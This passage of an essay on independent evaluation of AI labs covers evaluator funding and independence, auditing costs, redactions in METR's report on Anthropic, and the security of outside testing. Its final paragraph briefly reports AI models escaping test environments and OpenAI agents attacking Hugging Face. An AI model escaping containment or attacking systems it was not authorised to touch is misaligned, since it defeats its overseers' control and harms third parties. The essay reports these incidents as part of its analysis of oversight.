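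Illinois has gone further with an audit law, and California with a registry of auditors. A registry can help companies find qualified auditors, but it doesn't by itself give auditors a right to inspect anything.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this condition. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Its funders include AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR still depends on the companies for access, so it has some reason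 to avoid offending them.

The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is less independent. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the people who run the joint business may not want their colleagues to embarrass Anthropic.

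Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better. With pooled funding, all the companies would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would choose the evaluator. An evaluator that published an unwelcome report would then be less likely to lose its next contract.

### Cost, secrecy and security

Frequent revision costs money. In the first cleaning of SWE-bench, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, for a total of at least 5,097 reviews. If each review took an hour, that was about two and a half years of work for one person. The industry can afford this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. AI can do some of the screening, but OpenAI's human reviewers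 found more broken tasks than its agents did, so the agents can't yet replace them.

A shortage of evaluators may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Six people probably can't cover everything, but they could choose at random which training runs and incident reports to examine, so that Anthropic would not know in advance what they would check. Euro NCAP does something similar with simulated crashes.

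Secrecy has already limited what readers can learn. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an investigation separate from the embedded programme. METR's researchers estimated that the pace at which Anthropic was improving its models had roughly doubled in a year. The report says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative.

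Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. This is a serious argument, because an evaluation that sped up every developer could increase the danger it was meant to measure.

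But a developer could keep the evidence from rivals while letting a regulator or a second evaluator read the full version in confidence. That reader could then state publicly whether the evidence supported the conclusions. METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which of METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

Outside testers also create security risks. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Anthropic also worries that evaluators who work for several companies could leak its model designs. The METR team at Anthropic therefore uses Anthropic's hardware, and even other METR researchers cannot see its work.

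After its models escaped from test environments, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. It has since resumed them with new requirements for the testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Strict requirements are sensible for a model that can hack real systems, but they are a weak reason to leave all the testing to developers, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, itself a developer.
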